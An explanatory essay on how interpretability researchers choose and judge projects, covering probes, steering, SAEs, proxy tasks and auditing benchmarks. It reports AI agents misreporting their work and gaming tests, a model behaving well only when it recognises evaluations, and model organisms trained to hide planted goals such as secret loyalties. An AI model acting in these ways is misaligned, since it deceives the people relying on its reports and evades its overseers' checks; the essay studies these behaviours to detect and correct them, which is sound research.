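# Choosing practical projects in interpretability research

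## What is research on model internals, and why is it hard to choose a project in it?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain why neural networks behave as they do. Their behavior needs explaining because engineers write the training procedure for a large language model, not the rules by which it answers. The procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well and follows instructions, and engineers do not know beforehand what any one number will end up doing. Many interpretability researchers therefore study the model internals, which are the numbers that training produces and the intermediate results that the network computes as it produces an answer. Some want better science, some want more reliable products, and many work on AI safety and worry about what a more powerful system might conceal.

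A developer asks a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, to fix a bug and run the tests. The agent edits the code and reports that all tests pass, but the command log contains no test run. Why did the model say the tests passed?

Similar incidents have happened in practice. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) filtered 16,586 issues that users of AI coding tools had filed on GitHub and confirmed 547 safety failures by hand. In one, a developer had told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code and leave the existing code alone. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, then falsely reported that it had reverted the change.

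*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured deceptive behaviour under controlled conditions. Each task had a neutral version and a version with an inducement, such as a threat, a reward or a lax check on the work. On coding tasks, the inducements raised the rate of deceptive behaviour from 1.6% to 31.7% for GPT 5.6-Sol and from 20.4% to 64.4% for Claude Opus 5. Those figures cover gaming the tests as well as lying about them. Another AI model judged the behaviour, and it agreed with human annotators on 97% of a sample of 100 cases. So there is decent evidence about when agents misreport their work, but it is much harder to find out what happens inside the model when they do.

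### The network and the tools

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then processes these lists, with each layer doing arithmetic and passing its result to the next, until the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The numbers that the layers multiply by are called weights, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next once training has set them. The intermediate results are called activations, and they differ with every input. If the coding agent has any internal trace that no test ever ran, that trace is somewhere in its activations when it writes "all tests pass".

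Researchers have half a dozen common ways of looking, most of which Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, survey.

The easiest approach is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. This doesn't require examining the internals. If the agent wrote "the test runner keeps timing out, I'll report success", that is a very good lead, but it may not have written anything like that. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) describes a possible gap between what an AI outputs and what it "thinks" internally, and a tidy chain of thought doesn't rule out that gap.

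A probe is a small classifier trained on activations. For the coding agent, a researcher would collect many transcripts, label each test report true or false, and record the activation vector *a* at the moment of reporting. The simplest probe computes a score, *w · a + b*, and training picks *w* and *b* so that the score is high for false reports and low for true ones. A probe that works on new transcripts is evidence that the activations contain information about whether the report is true, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information.

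Steering tests whether changing the activations changes the model's behaviour. The researcher averages the activations over false reports and subtracts the average over true ones to get a direction *v*, the steering vector. While the model runs, she replaces the activations *a* with *a − kv*, where *k* sets the size of the change. If false reports become rarer as *k* grows and the model otherwise works as before, the direction is related to the behaviour.

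Activation patching is more local. It needs two runs that differ in one respect. Here, the log contains a passing test in run A but not in run B. The researcher copies a single activation from A into B, at one layer and one token, and lets the rest of the computation continue. If "all tests pass" becomes much more probable, the activation at that location carries information that affects the report. Repeating this at many locations gives a rough map of where such information is.

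All of these start from a question that the researcher already has. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can turn up things nobody thought to ask about. It is a second network, which learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few components drawn from a very large stock:

*a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ*, with nearly all the *f*s equal to zero.

Training rewards a small reconstruction error and few active components. The researcher then looks at the texts on which a given component is strongest and tries to guess what it represents. With luck, the researcher might find a component that is active when the agent asserts something it has not checked.

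Finally, a circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that together carry out one behaviour. Work from 2022 studied how a model picks out the indirect object of a sentence. For example, after "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, recalls that the circuit for this small behaviour had more than two dozen attention heads (units that carry information from one place in the text to another), each with 64 channels, and that the work did not attempt to explain the other main kind of component. His group at OpenAI has since found circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. It trained new, unusually sparse models from scratch to do this, which makes the comparison less direct, as he acknowledges. A false test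 report at the end of a long coding session is a much larger behaviour to trace than any of these.

### Explaining a model, and other uses of its internals

These tools can be used for purposes other than explanation. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced a change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025). The post sorts research into four categories, based on whether it uses the model's internals (its weights or activations) and whether it aims to explain the model's behaviour.

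| | Explaining behaviour | Other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses internals** | Mechanistic interpretability. Example: finding SAE components that respond to whether the model knows facts about a person or thing | Controlling or monitoring a model through its internals. Example: subtracting a steering vector so that a model stops behaving differently under test |
| **Does not use internals** | Black-box interpretability. Example: starting the model's answer for it with "My secret plan is" and reading how it goes on | Standard machine learning. Example: fine-tuning, which means further training on chosen data |

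Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando found the example in the top left by accident while studying why models make things up. They noticed components that seemed to track whether the model recognised the entity in the question. By steering with these components, they could make a model invent an answer when it would otherwise have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to an easy question.

The one in the top right comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company's alignment tests had found no misbehaviour, because the model was good at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness, derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The team could do this with only a very incomplete understanding of what was going on inside the model.

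Nanda and colleagues call the top-right cell "model internals", for lack of a better name. This is a little confusing because work in both top cells deals with model internals. They say their team used to work only in the top-left cell but now considers everything except standard machine learning within its scope.

The false test report could lead to a project in any of the four cells. One researcher looks for the circuit behind it, and another trains a probe to flag such reports. A third reads the chain of thought, forms a hunch and tests it by editing the prompt. A fourth fine-tunes the model on honest reports without investigating why it lied. These projects have different chances of success, and a researcher can't tell from the incident alone which one is worth the next three months.

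### Why it is hard to choose

In most of machine learning, researchers find out fairly soon whether an idea was any good, because a new method has to score better than the old ones on an established benchmark. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that interpretability lacks such a signal, and much of the reason is that there is usually no known correct answer to check an explanation against. The false report, for example, could have several explanations. The agent may have lost track in a long session and taken an earlier test run for a current one, or it may have misread an error message. Training may have rewarded cheerful summaries regardless of the facts. Or the model may represent quite clearly that no test ran, and write the opposite. The developer would see the same report in all four cases. Xu and colleagues could judge whether their agents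 misrepresented the facts because they had written the facts into the tasks themselves. Researchers have no similar record of what a model's activations mean, because nobody wrote them.

Researchers can get around this by building a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known property, such as a hidden goal. They can then check a method's results against that property. But they still need to know whether a method that finds a planted goal would also find one that arose on its own.

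Without an answer key, a wrong explanation can survive for a long time, and some wrong explanations are very convincing. Suppose an SAE component is strongest on twenty transcripts, and in all twenty the agent claims to have run tests that it did not run. The component might represent false reports, but it might instead respond to any talk of tests, or to the upbeat tone of a closing summary. To tell which, a researcher would have to look at honest transcripts and at the many cases where the component is weakly active. Sharkey and colleagues discuss such interpretability illusions among the field's open problems.

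Interventions are a stronger check than observation, but they can also mislead. Nanda and colleagues raise this concern about their own favourite example. The vector that Lindsey's team subtracted might have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case the steering would have caused the 8% rather than revealed it. Nanda's team doesn't think this happened, but says the possibility has to be ruled out. Patching has a different weakness, called self-repair, in which other parts of a network may compensate when a researcher alters one part. An important part can therefore seem to do nothing.

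The remaining difficulty is how to measure progress. Many measures only compare interpretability methods with one another. For example, one SAE may reconstruct activations with less error than another, but Nanda and colleagues, who spent much of 2024 on SAEs, found it unclear what a lower but nonzero error means for anything one would want to do with SAEs. Gao is more hopeful about measurement, but reports that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures he and his colleagues can devise, so they have to use weaker ones. Interpretability methods can also do poorly when researchers compare them with other approaches. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a benchmark on which plain prompting and fine-tuning often beat interpretability methods at steering a model's behaviour.

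The coding agent illustrates this last problem. A researcher could spend months on a new kind of probe for false test reports, show that it beats older probes, and publish. But a short script that searches the command log for a test run would catch the agent in the example without using activations. Internals could still be useful because the script can't distinguish confusion from deceit and doesn't help where there is no log. Still, comparing the probe with the script changes which project is worth doing, and a researcher who compares probes only with other probes won't discover this. Reviewers may not point it out either. According to Orgad and colleagues, interpretability papers can get published on the novelty of the method alone, and reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering.

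### How the question came to a head

In 2022 and 2023, newcomers looking for a project usually picked a problem that looked feasible from a published list of open problems. Neel Nanda's list of 200 was among the best known. From 2023 through 2024, a wave of work on sparse autoencoders gave a good part of the field a shared technique and a shared set of things to improve.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* appeared in January 2025 and in a journal that September. Its many authors include researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities. Nanda and David Bau are both among them, though by the end of 2025 they were on different sides of an argument about priorities.

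On 1 December 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks in favour of concrete safety problems. Gao defended the older goal on 5 December, and Bau defended curiosity on 9 December in a piece adapted from a NeurIPS workshop talk. The exchange was friendlier than the titles suggest. Gao thanks Nanda for comments on his draft, and Nanda and colleagues thank Bau for comments on theirs. By 18 December the two positions had settled names. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), a response to both Nanda and Gao, describes pragmatic interpretability as grounding problems in measurable safety tasks, and ambitious interpretability as seeking a full understanding of networks from the bottom up.

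In 2026, Orgad and colleagues proposed judging interpretability research, whichever camp it comes from, by its actionability, meaning how far a finding enables decisions and interventions outside the field. Their paper grew partly out of a 2025 workshop on actionability, where 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who marked them as not actionable enough.

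## How can a researcher tell whether a question is worth answering?

It is interesting to ask why a coding agent reported tests that it never ran, but the question's importance depends on what someone could do with the answer. Interpretability researchers have proposed several ways to check whether an answer would be useful before running an experiment.

### From a theory of change to a North Star

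A theory of change is the chain of steps by which research should lead to a good outcome. For Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, that outcome is that the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people at most intellectual work) goes well. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* works through a hypothetical project that starts from the wish to catch a scheming AI, meaning one that pursues its own goals while hiding them from the people who oversee it.

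Nobody can work on that outcome directly because it is too broad and concerns systems more capable than today's. So the team splits it into smaller problems and picks one as the North Star, an intermediate goal that would bring the outcome closer. One candidate is identifying hidden goals in powerful future systems, and another is detecting when those systems deceive people. These lead to different projects. For hidden goals, researchers can train a model organism with a secret goal and ask colleagues who don't know the goal to find it. For deception, they can collect lies that present models tell without being told to and see whether a method detects them. The team's example is a model lying when asked whether it faked its tests. Exercises like these are proxy tasks, which stand in for the North Star on today's models.

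Catching a false test report is therefore a first step towards detecting deception in general, and then towards catching a schemer. Any of these steps could fail. Nanda and colleagues worry most about the first, because researchers would need good grounds for thinking that the model was deceiving anyone and hadn't just misread a log. They say it would be reasonable to put off work on lie detection until someone finds better examples. The hidden-goal task has a flaw too. In the best-known exercise of this kind, by Marks and colleagues, the investigators had a dataset that included some of the suspicious documents used to plant the goal, so some of the winning solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search.

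Nanda and colleagues also use the North Star to judge whether an insight matters, because success on a task is evidence that the insight is true, but it could still be unimportant. Looking back at their own earlier work, they see no clear North Star behind reducing the reconstruction error of SAEs.

A North Star can also keep a project going when its methods fail. Training data sometimes contains a misleading cue that nobody can realistically remove, such as hints that the model is in a training environment. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, whom the team supervised, took as their North Star controlling what a model learns during fine-tuning despite such a cue. They kept this goal through several unsuccessful methods and candidate datasets, until they found that removing unwanted concepts from the activations during fine-tuning worked.

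### Four ways interpretability might help

On the same day, Google DeepMind's team published a companion post, *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?* (2025), describing the four theories of change it finds most plausible. The team thinks interpretability is good at producing qualitative insights, including unexpected ones, but weak at being complete or precise. It chose theories that suit the field's strengths, so none of them requires proof that a model is safe.

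The team calls the first one the science of misalignment. If a model puts a security hole into monitoring code, its developers need to know whether it was scheming or just confused, because scheming calls for an alarm and a much more thorough fix. The team describes the aim as "narrow incrimination" instead of "universal exoneration", meaning that researchers gather evidence about one act and don't try to show that the model would never misbehave. The false test report is a small example of the same kind of problem.

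Interpretability could also make other safety research work better. Steering against evaluation awareness let Anthropic keep using alignment tests that its model had learned to recognise. Researchers who develop a safety technique can learn what it changed by comparing the model before and after. The team also wants researchers to find out which changes to training would make the chain of thought unreliable, since reading it is currently one of the most useful ways to monitor a model.

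Another theory of change comes from AI control, the study of how to get useful work out of a possibly misaligned model without letting it do serious harm. Control relies on monitors that run all the time, so they have to use little compute. Probes use very little because they reuse activations the model already computes. But the team thinks interpretability has only a limited role here. Control researchers can test a set of safeguards by measuring how well a model defeats it on purpose, but they have no equally robust way to measure how much an interpretability technique adds to those safeguards.

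The last possibility is to use a model's internals during training, as Casademunt and Juang did. The obvious alternative is better training data. Developers would also have to change their training systems a good deal, so the benefit would need to be large.

The team makes an exception for work that makes present models safer, provided that people outside interpretability really use it. It welcomes such work even without a theory of change for AGI, which seems a sensible hedge. The team reasons that many current ideas about the future may be wrong, and that a group that had kept making real models safer would probably have done something valuable anyway.

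### Does the problem need interpretability at all?

A researcher can easily write a plausible chain of steps without showing that interpretability is the right way to take them. Sam Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, proposes a stricter check in *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* (2025). If a bad behaviour is easy to elicit and to recognise from the model's inputs and outputs, he expects ordinary machine learning to deal with it better than interpretability would. Developers can collect examples, label the good and bad answers, and train on them. Interpretability has a chance where something structural prevents this.

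One such obstacle is a lack of suitable data. Suppose that all the chest X-rays showing pneumonia come from one hospital and all the others come from a second. A classifier can do well by learning to recognise the hospital, and fixing the data might mean moving sick patients between hospitals. Marks and colleagues studied a harmless version of this problem, in which a classifier had to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, all the professors were male and all the nurses were female. The researchers identified the concepts that the classifier relied on and removed the irrelevant ones. The resulting classifier sorted people by profession, although the researchers had never used a biography of a male nurse.

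The other obstruction is that the model may know something its overseers don't. When there is a command log, a script can recognise the coding agent's false report, so developers can penalise it in training. But the agent might knowingly game the tests in a way too subtle for any reviewer to notice. Marks suggests finding out whether a model believes the statement that its code contains no such tricks, which is a better project than the original but a harder one. He also warns that in all the work he knows of on classifying statements as true or false, asking the model with a well-tuned prompt would have been a very strong competitor.

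Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 passes this check, because developers struggle to write tests realistic enough to fool a model that is good at spotting tests. Most other uses of steering fail it, which fits the AxBench results. The check assumes that the aim is a well-behaved model, so researchers who want to understand networks for their own sake won't find it persuasive.

### Robustly useful settings

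For researchers who would rather explore than start with a goal, Nanda and colleagues recommend a robustly useful setting, an area of study that looks valuable under several theories of change. They admit that the concept is fuzzy and subjective, and they explain it mainly through examples.

Google DeepMind's team puts the most emphasis on reasoning models, which developers train to produce long chains of thought. The usual tools examine how a model produces a single token. The team estimates that a model with about 50 layers can perform about 100 steps of computation in sequence for one token, but about 100,000 over a chain of thought of 1,000 tokens. Suppose a model solving a maths problem spends fifty sentences on a wrong approach, writes "Wait", checks its work, changes course and gets the right answer. The step that mattered could be noticing the mistake, choosing the new approach or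 carrying it out, and standard tools give no obvious way to tell which. Researchers supervised by the team found a partial solution. They have the model finish its reasoning 100 times from just before a given sentence and 100 times from just after it. If the share of right answers changes, the sentence mattered. Progress here would help people who investigate misbehaviour, build monitors or want to know whether models have anything like beliefs.

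Real cases of bad behaviour in deployed models, such as the false test report, are another such setting. Studying them could improve lie detectors, auditing methods or training, and a researcher doesn't have to know in advance which.

A third setting is fine-tuning, where researchers can study what a model learns. One project compared models before and after the training that teaches them to reason at length. They differed mainly in a few behaviors, such as going back to correct a mistake. Before the training, the models could already do this if someone inserted the word "wait", but they were bad at identifying when to go back.

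Whether a question is worth answering also depends on how many other people are working in the area. Nanda and colleagues argue that the less explored an area is, the more easy discoveries remain in it, and that it was much easier to have a large impact by working on reasoning models than on SAEs. They advise looking for odd or inconvenient phenomena rather than following up viral findings, because many other people will have the same idea for a follow-up. Their advice on particular areas will date quickly, though, because they wrote it in December 2025 and telling a whole field that an area is neglected is likely to draw people into it.

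An area can also be empty because nobody can make progress there yet. Some experimental models reason in vectors instead of words, which would make their reasoning unreadable. Google DeepMind's team thinks the industry will probably move to such models and that preparing for them is a high priority. But it thinks researchers can't do much useful work now, because nobody knows which of today's designs resemble the future ones. The Bau Lab, David Bau's research group, teaches students to check that a model shows the behaviour they care about, that it is small enough to study, and that they can learn something by looking inside it. Many projects fail the last check, and a researcher may not find out until she has started.

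### Toy models and planted goals

Nanda and colleagues leave three popular subjects off their list of robustly useful settings: toy models, tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small, and constructed model organisms. They think these are so artificial, and so different from the most advanced models, that a researcher can easily spend time on quirks that don't generalise. They don't rule out such projects, but they want them to have a more convincing North Star and proxy task.

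This is somewhat at odds with the team's other statements. In the same post, they praise model organisms for their known answers, and the hidden-goal exercise would be impossible without one. Their companion post lists building better model organisms as valuable work. Orgad and colleagues also value simplified tasks and small models as controlled testbeds, but warn that findings may not transfer to realistic settings. Toy models have also led to discoveries that people on several sides of these arguments admire. For example, a small network trained only on move sequences from the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board. Nanda's team cites this as a success of open-ended discovery.

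Asking what the project will contribute resolves much of the conflict. A planted goal is useful for testing a method but much less useful for learning how models come to have goals, since the researcher put it there. Nanda and colleagues similarly distinguish contributing a method from contributing an understanding of some phenomenon, and they think most safety-relevant contributions are currently methods. They are keen on model organisms built to show one specific property and less keen on attempts to build a general replica of a misaligned future model. For the coding agent, a researcher could train a model to lie about its tests and use it to compare two lie detectors, but she shouldn't expect to learn from it why Claude or GPT does so.

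### Who would do anything differently?

Orgad and colleagues judge importance by asking what somebody outside interpretability could do with a finding. They call work actionable if it yields insights about a model that guide actions toward some goal other than interpretability. A decision counts as an action only if people make it because of the insight and would not have made it otherwise. For example, if a developer would have added a check of the command log anyway, her decision to add it after seeing a probe's results doesn't count.

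Their test is broader than the DeepMind team's because the goal needn't concern safety. Making a model cheaper or helping a doctor know when to overrule a diagnosis would count.

They rate actionability on two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action, from a vague remark that the findings could inform safety research up to exact instructions. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps, from an untested idea up to systematic measurement of results outside the field. Their paper sorts a number of existing projects this way, including these three:

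- **The circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 Small**, by Wang and colleagues, is low on both. It recommended no particular action, so there was nothing to validate, although later researchers built on it.
- **A study of retrieval heads**, by Zhao and colleagues, is high on concreteness and low on validation. It examined attention heads in models trained on synthetic data to handle longer texts. Orgad and colleagues class it with work that proposes definite ways to improve training or deployment but doesn't test them.
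- **New chess concepts from AlphaZero**, by Schut and colleagues, is high on both. The researchers extracted concepts from DeepMind's chess-playing system that were new to human players and showed that they could teach them to grandmasters.

Nothing in their scheme combines low concreteness with high validation, presumably because nobody can test an action that nobody has specified.

These ratings describe a project when it appears, and it may become useful later. In 2021 Geva and colleagues proposed that certain layers of a language model work like a memory that looks up stored values. They suggested no specific application, but other researchers used the idea to edit facts inside models. Orgad and colleagues call such exploratory work imperative, though it doesn't often lead to applications this directly. They cite a 2024 study by Mosbach and colleagues, which found that other researchers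 cite interpretability papers mostly for their concepts, not for changes to training, architecture or evaluation.

The paper ends with a six-point checklist, which is easier to follow with the coding agent in mind:

1. **Define a clear goal.** The project might aim to catch false test reports where no log exists.
2. **Identify the audience.** An engineer debugging the agent needs explanations of particular errors, while an auditor needs a summary of the whole system.
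3. **Propose concrete actions.** For instance, the agent's operators could hold back any report that a probe flags.
4. **Validate empirically.** Where possible, the researcher should carry out the action herself and measure what happens.
5. **Evaluate in realistic settings.** This means large models and real coding sessions, not short synthetic ones.
6. **Use practical measures of success.** The method should beat prompting and fine-tuning, work on other models, leave unrelated abilities intact and give explanations that its audience can use.

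A researcher can write down her answers to the first three points before she runs any experiments. If she has no answer to the third, the project is exploratory. It may still be worth doing, but she shouldn't justify it by its practical benefits.

### Segerie's attack on the usual justifications

People questioned the reasons given for interpretability research before any of these tests existed. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie reviewed twenty reasons that Nanda had listed the year before and rejected most of them. He mainly argued that other methods could probably do better at whatever people hoped to do with interpretability. For example, he thought clever prompting or reading a model's chain of thought was a more promising way to find out whether the model is deceptive.

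Segerie was most confident in his criticism of what Nanda called enumerative safety, which means listing everything a network represents and checking the list for danger. He objected that no single component is dangerous in itself. One that responds to pictures of guns could belong to a dangerous system or to one that is just good at recognising guns. He also thought interpretability could do harm by giving people a false sense of control or by helping developers build more powerful models. He thought it attracted too many newcomers as well. At the end of one training programme in June 2023, 14 of the 16 research projects were about interpretability. He wanted the work to continue with a smaller share of people.

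The first commenter strongly disagreed, arguing that nobody can foresee the uses of a real breakthrough and that interpretability is the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning. He thought safety researchers spent too much effort reasoning backwards from the outcomes they wanted and too little following up problems that gave them quick feedback. Segerie replied that this argument proved too much and that someone still had to weigh each research direction on its merits. Both agreed that too many junior researchers were choosing interpretability. Another commenter thought that anyone who wanted a principled theory of deep learning should work on one directly and use interpretability to find where existing theories fail.

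Later work supports much of Segerie's case. Reading the chain of thought has proved so useful that Nanda's team now recommends it as one of the first things to try. SAEs, the field's main hope for listing what a model represents, still leave errors that show no sign of going away. The team also concedes much of his point about enumerative safety by looking for particular problems in a model rather than trying to prove it has none, although researchers who still aim for full understanding have not conceded it.

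Segerie's claim that interpretability had nothing to offer against deception looks weaker now. Researchers have since extracted a planted goal from a model organism, though some purely behavioural methods also worked there. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is better evidence against him, because Nanda and colleagues can't think of another method they would expect to outperform steering there. Segerie could reply that he doubted in 2023 whether steering counts as interpretability, and Nanda's team doesn't count this use of it as interpretability either. So the audit is a stronger argument for working with model internals than for explaining them.

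Segerie was more clearly wrong about learning from models. He argued that people would not gain radically new knowledge by looking inside a network, and he cited an early study of AlphaZero that had searched only for chess concepts people already knew. Schut and colleagues later found new chess concepts in AlphaZero. This is only one success, in a board game, but it is the kind of result Segerie thought unlikely.

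The evidence has supported his concern that interpretability research could speed up AI. He complained that research on induction heads (attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what came next) was already helping people design better architectures. Orgad and colleagues report that this research directly influenced the design of Mamba, a newer kind of language model, and list this among interpretability's successes.

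## What shows that a project is making progress?

A researcher with a clear North Star usually can't measure how close she is to it, because it concerns models that nobody has built yet. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind advises her to measure progress on a proxy task instead, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* defines as an objective task that gives empirical feedback and tracks progress toward the North Star. The team checks a candidate task by asking whether success at it would make a researcher more confident that she had made progress on the North Star. If it wouldn't, she needs a different task.

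The probe for false test reports has the detection of deception in future models as its North Star. One possible task is to beat older probes on transcripts in which researchers instructed a model to lie. A high score would be weak evidence of progress, since the probe may only have learned to recognise the instruction. A better task would be to flag false reports from ordinary coding sessions while ignoring honest mistakes. Success would be more convincing, but someone would first have to sort the lies from the mistakes.

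### How a proxy task differs from a benchmark

A benchmark can serve as a proxy task, but two methods with the same score may not deserve the same confidence. Obeso and Ferrando, for example, changed whether a model answered or said "I don't know" by steering with their components for recognised people and things. Nanda and colleagues point out that there are many ways to cheat at this. A researcher could search directly for a steering vector that interferes with "I don't know" and get the same leaderboard score, but learn nothing about how the model recognises anything. They found Obeso and Ferrando's result interesting because the components came from an SAE, through a search that made no reference to refusing to answer.

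Marks uses the term "downstream tasks" for something that Nanda's team considers extremely similar to its own "proxy tasks." The team prefers its term partly because it wants every task paired with a North Star, since a downstream task can confirm an insight that is true but unimportant. It also wants the word "proxy" to remind researchers that the task isn't their real goal and may stop being useful. In applied interpretability, however, the task is the goal, so a company that wants to catch people misusing its model today can measure how many it catches.

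A proxy stands in for a future problem, so it can have rules that would make no sense in a product. For example, people may one day have to interpret a system whose outputs are too advanced for them to judge. Researchers could imitate this by never reading a current model's outputs themselves and only showing them to a weaker model.

### Predictions as proxy tasks

When a project aims to explain something, its proxy task can be a single prediction that might turn out false. For example, if one direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, then removing that direction should make the model comply. Nanda and colleagues used this prediction in earlier work and count it as a proxy task. A researcher could also predict the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from acting deceptively.

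For example, in *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) showed Google's Gemma-3-27B a script with a function that takes two parameters, named *max* and *min*, and returns a random number. When called with 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. One explanation is that the parameter names caused this mistake, which predicts that neutral names would prevent it. When the researchers' automated investigator renamed the parameters *a* and *b*, Gemma made the mistake in one of 30 responses.

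Nanda's team asks researchers not to phrase such predictions only in interpretability terms. Reporting that an SAE component has a causal effect and that its strongest examples look like evaluation awareness would be weak evidence. It would be better to report that steering with a vector made from prompts about evaluations increases blackmail, because someone who doesn't believe in SAE components can check that. A researcher who thinks the coding agent lost track of an earlier test run could predict that deleting that run from the transcript will stop the false report. If the agent still claims that the tests passed, she has to drop or revise her explanation.

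### A focused project from start to finish

Casademunt and Juang's work on concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) shows how a proxy task can guide a whole project. Their theory of change was that developers would benefit from more direct control over what a model learns from fine-tuning. Their North Star was to keep that control when the training data contains a misleading cue that nobody can remove.

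The researchers turned this into a strict proxy task. Every training example contains the cue, and they have to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. This rules out the easy solution of adding a few examples without the cue. Failure is also visible, because a model that has learned the cue will give wrong answers on test examples where the cue doesn't match the right answer.

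Some early ideas failed. One was to intervene on the gradients, the signals that determine how training adjusts each weight, by removing the part that pointed along an unwanted concept. What finally worked was removing the concepts from the activations. If the columns of a matrix *U* are perpendicular directions of length one that together span the unwanted concepts, the operation replaces each activation *a* with

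*a′ = a − UUᵀa*.

The second term is the part of the activation that lies along those directions. Removing it during fine-tuning means the model has to fit the training data in some other way. Casademunt and Juang used the method to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also behaves badly in unrelated conversations.

The proxy task was useful because it stayed much the same while the methods changed, so the researchers could tell failed ideas from successful ones. By the team's own test question, success on the task should raise confidence in the North Star, but only up to a point, because researchers have to identify an unwanted concept before they can remove it. A very capable model might pick up on hints in its training environment that its developers never noticed, and the proxy task doesn't cover that case.

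### The hidden-objective auditing game

The best-known proxy task for finding hidden goals is the auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They built a model organism from a variant of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 in two stages. First, they continued its training on text that included documents about an invented University of Oxford study. The study supposedly listed 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Some biases were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others dangerous, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Then they trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this. Its hidden goal was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

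Human teams who didn't know the goal then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. The game yielded several ways to uncover the goal, including using SAEs and having the model write the user's next message instead of its own. The second method worked because the model had learned to keep the goal secret only when speaking as the assistant.

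Later experiments support the DeepMind team's caveat that some solutions to the game amounted to text search. Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which made the game repeatable. The agent succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model organism, but failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the Oxford study. The SAE may therefore have worked mainly as an elaborate tool for finding incriminating text. An auditor of a real model couldn't assume that such documents exist.

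### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tried to play the game without those documents. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives an activation *a* and writes a short text about it. The reconstructor receives only that text and produces an estimate *â* of the activation. Training rewards the pair for making *â* close to *a*. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) contrasts this with an SAE, because an NLA uses ordinary English from the start, while people have to label an SAE's components afterwards.

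The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

*FVE = 1 − E‖a − â‖² / E‖a − ā‖²*,

where *ā* is the average activation and *E* means an average over many activations. Always guessing *ā* scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The researchers first trained both models on summaries of text, which brought the score to about 0.3 or 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Nothing in the score requires the text to be true or even readable. In early experiments without the summaries, some verbalizers drifted into gibberish while the score went up.

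The researchers then gave an AI agent the model from the auditing game. To win, the agent had to discover that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited errors in reward models. Agents with an NLA could do this without access to the training data. Typically, an agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read the NLA's descriptions of the activations, which identified the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. SAEs trained on the same generic data didn't reliably help. Agents that could search the text from the first training stage often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once, which supports the worry about searching.

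This is an advance on the earlier audits, but two design choices helped the NLA. Its makers started it from a copy of the model under investigation, which had been trained on the documents, although an auditor inside a company could do the same. They also placed it at a layer where earlier work had located a component for reward-model bias. The output of NLAs at a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor facing an unknown goal wouldn't know in advance which layer to choose.

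### AuditBench

With a single target model, it is hard to tell whether a tool is good at finding hidden goals in general or only that model's goal. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 targets from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests and passing off hardcoded test answers as complete solutions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it, then trained two versions of each resulting model not to confess, using a different method for each. The tougher method also penalised confessions directly.

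An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any of them was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The table shows its success rate with some of the additional tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw text for the target to continue, with a second model writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
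| Having the target write the user's messages, with a second model's prompts | 53.2% |
| Starting the target's answers for it, with a second model's prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

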